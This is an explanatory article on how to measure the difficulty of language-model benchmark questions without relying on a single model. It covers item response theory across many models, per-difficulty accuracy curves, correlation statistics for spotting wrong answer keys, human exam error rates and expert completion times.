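Testing a range of models several times each removes most of the effect of luck and of quirks specific to one model. If one model out of twelve has a blind spot, the question's average pass rate falls by at most about 8 percentage points, whereas a filter that used only that model would classify the question as hard. In a 2026 study of benchmark difficulty, Sun and colleagues fitted item response theory to the answers of 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, using up to 32 attempts per question. They left out one model at a time and concluded that 12 were enough for stable estimates of difficulty.

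Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a richer version of the theory called PSN-IRT, in which two neural networks estimate the properties of the models and of the items:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, c is the chance of success by guessing, and d, the *feasibility*, is the highest chance of success that even a very able model can reach. The Rasch model fixes d at 1. If the best models match the answer key on a question only 40% of the time, the question's difficulty under the Rasch model must be above their ability. The richer version can instead give the question a moderate difficulty and a ceiling of 40%, and a ceiling that low is a reason to check the key.

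Zhou and colleagues applied this to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Feasibility was lowest for TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, and for GPQA Diamond. They took this as a sign of flawed questions, but the questions may be sound, since a sound question that none of the 12 models could answer would also seem to have low feasibility. The strongest of those models were from the generation of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and twelve models are few for estimating four numbers per question. GPQA Diamond kept only questions that two expert validators had answered correctly, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which used 114 models, flagged only 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it examined.

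PSN-IRT is more convincing as a way of choosing questions. Zhou and colleagues picked the 1,000 items with the most *Fisher information*, meaning those most useful for estimating a model's ability. Among the stronger models, the ranking on these items agreed closely with rankings based on human votes (a Kendall's tau of 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the items). Those values are consistent with a comparison of seven models in which the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from eight to one. With the weaker models included, tau rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. The sample is small, but the method has a clear advantage over filtering for questions that one model fails, because it selects questions for how well they distinguish between models.

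Pooling can't remove mistakes that the models share, which is why the nine judges in Kohli's experiment were only about as useful as two independent ones. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. The estimates correlated with human ratings at only 0.34, compared with 0.28 when they came from Qwen models alone, so adding other model families brought them slightly closer to human judgement.

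Pooling doesn't remove questions with wrong keys either. Adding more capable models only makes the mistaken estimate of their difficulty more precise.

### Report accuracy at each level of difficulty

A single score mixes how well a model does at each level of difficulty with how many questions the test has at that level:

overall score = sum over levels of (share of questions at that level × accuracy at that level)

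Filtering a test changes the share of questions at each difficulty level. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) proposed reporting the accuracy at each level separately, as a curve. Anyone who knows the original shares can then weight the accuracies by them to estimate the score on the original test.

They tried this on three collections of small images, using the average error of many earlier models as the measure of difficulty. They built harder versions of each collection in three ways, then trained and tested networks on them. These are the results for a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures:

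| How they built the harder set | Score on the harder test | Estimate for the original test | Actual score on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half random images, half the hardest | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| The same, with equal numbers of each kind of clothing among the hardest | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| The easiest images removed and hard ones added | 53.5% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

Two of the three estimates are within a point of the actual score. The third is almost four points too high, because balancing the kinds of clothing changed which images represented each level of difficulty. The correction works only if the images kept at each level are typical of all the images at that level.

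A filter based on one model violates that condition. Among questions of middling difficulty, it keeps the ones that happen to expose that model's weaknesses, so they aren't typical of their level. Questions that people wrote to fool a model have the same problem. The curve is therefore a good remedy when a builder adds hard questions at random from the original pool, but it is unreliable for most sets of questions chosen because a model failed them.

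The curves still show regressions that an average would hide. Networks trained on the harder sets usually did better on the hardest images and worse on the easier ones. In the worst case, a simple network trained on CIFAR-10 without the easiest images scored 24.5% on the original test, while the same network trained on ordinary images scored 43.2%.

Plotting a curve requires questions at every level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues measured the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions in each of 25 benchmarks. The gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range in eight of them, and 18% in the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. They prove that a benchmark can miss an improvement confined to such a gap, no matter how many times someone runs it. Removing every question that a model solves creates this kind of gap at the easy end.

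To fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, BenchFill has a language model rewrite existing questions until one lands near the middle of a gap. People then check the question. Adding three questions to each benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by 21% to 39% in total. However, the target difficulty comes from the same panel of models, so any weaknesses those models share also affect BenchFill.

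### Look for questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

None of these methods reliably tells a hard question from one with a wrong key. The failure rate can't do it alone, but the pattern of *which* models fail often can. Suppose five models have total scores of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and consider three questions:

| Question | Models that pass, by total score | Failure rate | Correlation with total score |
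|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60%, 70%, 80% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Hard | 80% | 80% | 0.71 |
| Wrong key | 40%, 60% | 60% | −0.58 |

The hard question has the highest failure rate, but only the question with the wrong answer key has a negative correlation between a model's strength and its score on that question. Weaker models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, while stronger models give the correct answer and are marked wrong.

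Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turn this idea into three statistics:

- **Item-total correlation** compares success on one question with the total score, as in the table.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares success on one question with success on each of the others. It treats each right or wrong answer as a sign of an underlying continuous skill.
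- **The scalability coefficient** adds up how strongly one question varies with the others, relative to what chance would produce.

If a single ability explains the scores, as the Rasch model assumes, success on one question should go with success on the others, so all three should be positive. A negative value means the question doesn't fit, and an expert should look at it.

For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. The share was lower on the other eight, though Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents 84% as the precision across all nine. On GSM8K, an expert using the method also found 16 flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

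Many of the faults were in the grading. One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions as graded on the Helm leaderboard and found that about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading.

They also report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second afterward. Most models score close to the top on GSM8K, so a model marked wrong on a few questions can drop many places. On Humanity's Last Exam, where scores were further apart, the corrections by Zhai and colleagues did not change the ranking.

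*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the feasibility parameter for the same purpose. It fits each question twice, once assuming that a very able model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would, and flags the question if the second fits better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. Ranking questions by how many models failed them was less accurate, at 73.5%. GPT-5.4 judged which questions were mislabelled, and it may share some of the panel's mistakes.

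Both methods need many different models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 questions ranked most suspicious in that audit were mislabelled, but the figure fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than Sun and colleagues needed to estimate difficulty.

The statistics can also flag sound questions. If a benchmark tests two different skills, models that are strong overall may be weak at one of them, and good questions on that skill will have negative correlations. The same happens when weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Response patterns therefore can't distinguish an error in the answer key from a weakness that the strongest models share, so an expert has to decide which it is.

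Checks based on correlation cannot assess a question that every model fails, because the scores on it don't vary. The strictest failure filters keep only these questions, so a builder should look for flaws in the full pool before filtering it. Getting builders to keep looking afterwards may be harder. According to Stanford HAI, most benchmark developers accept that measurements need to be more reliable, but many are reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

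### Use exam results

To compare models with a human measure of difficulty, *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected 664 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of them, the country's educational broadcaster had published error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students' answers.

These error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points examiners assigned to each problem explained only 15% and 5%, respectively. Measured human difficulty therefore predicts model accuracy better than examiners' estimates do, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

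The main advantage of measuring difficulty without relying on one model is that the measure stays the same whichever model a builder uses and however the builder runs it. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the 339 problems without reasoning and 93.2% with a high reasoning setting. A filter that keeps only the problems GPT-5.1 fails would have kept about 309 in the first case and 23 in the second.

Human error rates can also distinguish models with similar scores. Park and colleagues measure the share of problems on which a model does worse than students, then compare how much reasoning reduces that share on problems the students found hard and on those they found easy. If the share falls from 60% to 20% on hard problems and from 40% to 10% on easy ones, the result is 40 − 30, or +10. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 reached comparable accuracy, but their results were −4.0 and +24.3. Reasoning helped Sonnet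 4.5 much more on hard problems and Sonnet 4 slightly more on easy ones.

The students and the models took different versions of the test. Park and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice problems to require short answers, which removes the chance of guessing, so the students' published error rates are only a guide to how hard the new versions would be for people. The set is also nearly saturated, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 99.4%.

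The larger limitation is that few questions come with exam results. A benchmark builder can collect human answers, as AdvScore did, but this is expensive for specialist questions and impossible for tasks that nobody can do yet.

### Use expert time, and be careful with labels

METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, which also works for practical tasks that no exam covers. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 software tasks in about 80 families. Some task lengths come from people who did the work, and others are estimates. If someone has completed a task and passed its tests, we know it can be done, but a task with only an estimated length may have a flaw that makes it impossible. Because tasks in the same family are similar, the suite also provides less evidence than 230 unrelated tasks would.

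Long tasks are the hardest to time well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR has played down its data on how reliably people finish the tasks, because participants had little incentive to complete long ones. Yet testing strong models now requires long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. In a separate METR note (2026), a main contributor to the original research warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

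Asking an expert to label questions as easy or hard is much cheaper, but the labels may not predict models' accuracy well. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. An annotator had labelled each question easy, medium or hard by counting the reasoning steps it required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models. Of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 83.1% to 68.8%.

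This is evidence against measuring difficulty by counting steps. It is weaker evidence that people and models find different questions hard, because nobody measured how often people failed each question. But one non-specialist answered 60 of the medium and hard questions and, like the models, did worst on numerical reasoning.

Grading may also have hidden part of the trend. A strict text-matching program rejected 99 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill on three of the four types of question, but a small judge model accepted 93 of them. If that many failures come from how the answers are worded, the failures will have little to do with how many steps a question takes.

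The models' results were more informative than the labels. All 12 models had the same result on 148 of the questions, so those questions did not separate them. The 134 questions solved by four to nine models, a third of the total, accounted for 69% of the differences between pairs of models.

### Which remedy helps with which cause

No method handles every cause of failure, so a builder will usually need to combine at least two, such as a weighted sample of passes and a search for suspicious response patterns.

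| Remedy | Real difficulty | Blind spots | Flawed items | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sample of passed items | Not measured item by item | No longer distort the overall score | Return to their share of the pool | Cancels out on average |
| Many models with IRT | Measured for models | Removes one model's, but not shared ones | Remain and can look very hard | Mostly averages out |
| Accuracy at each difficulty level | Shows gains and losses by level | Remain if one model chose the items | Remain, often at the hardest level | Remains if one attempt set the levels |
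| Response patterns | Not measured | May flag those that strong models share | Finds many, for experts to confirm | Small effect with enough models |
| Exam error rates | Measured for people | Exposes items that people find easy | Remain unless someone checks the key | Doesn't depend on a model's luck |
| Expert completion time | Estimated for people | Exposes short tasks that models fail | Fewer if a person has passed the same tests | Doesn't depend on a model's luck |
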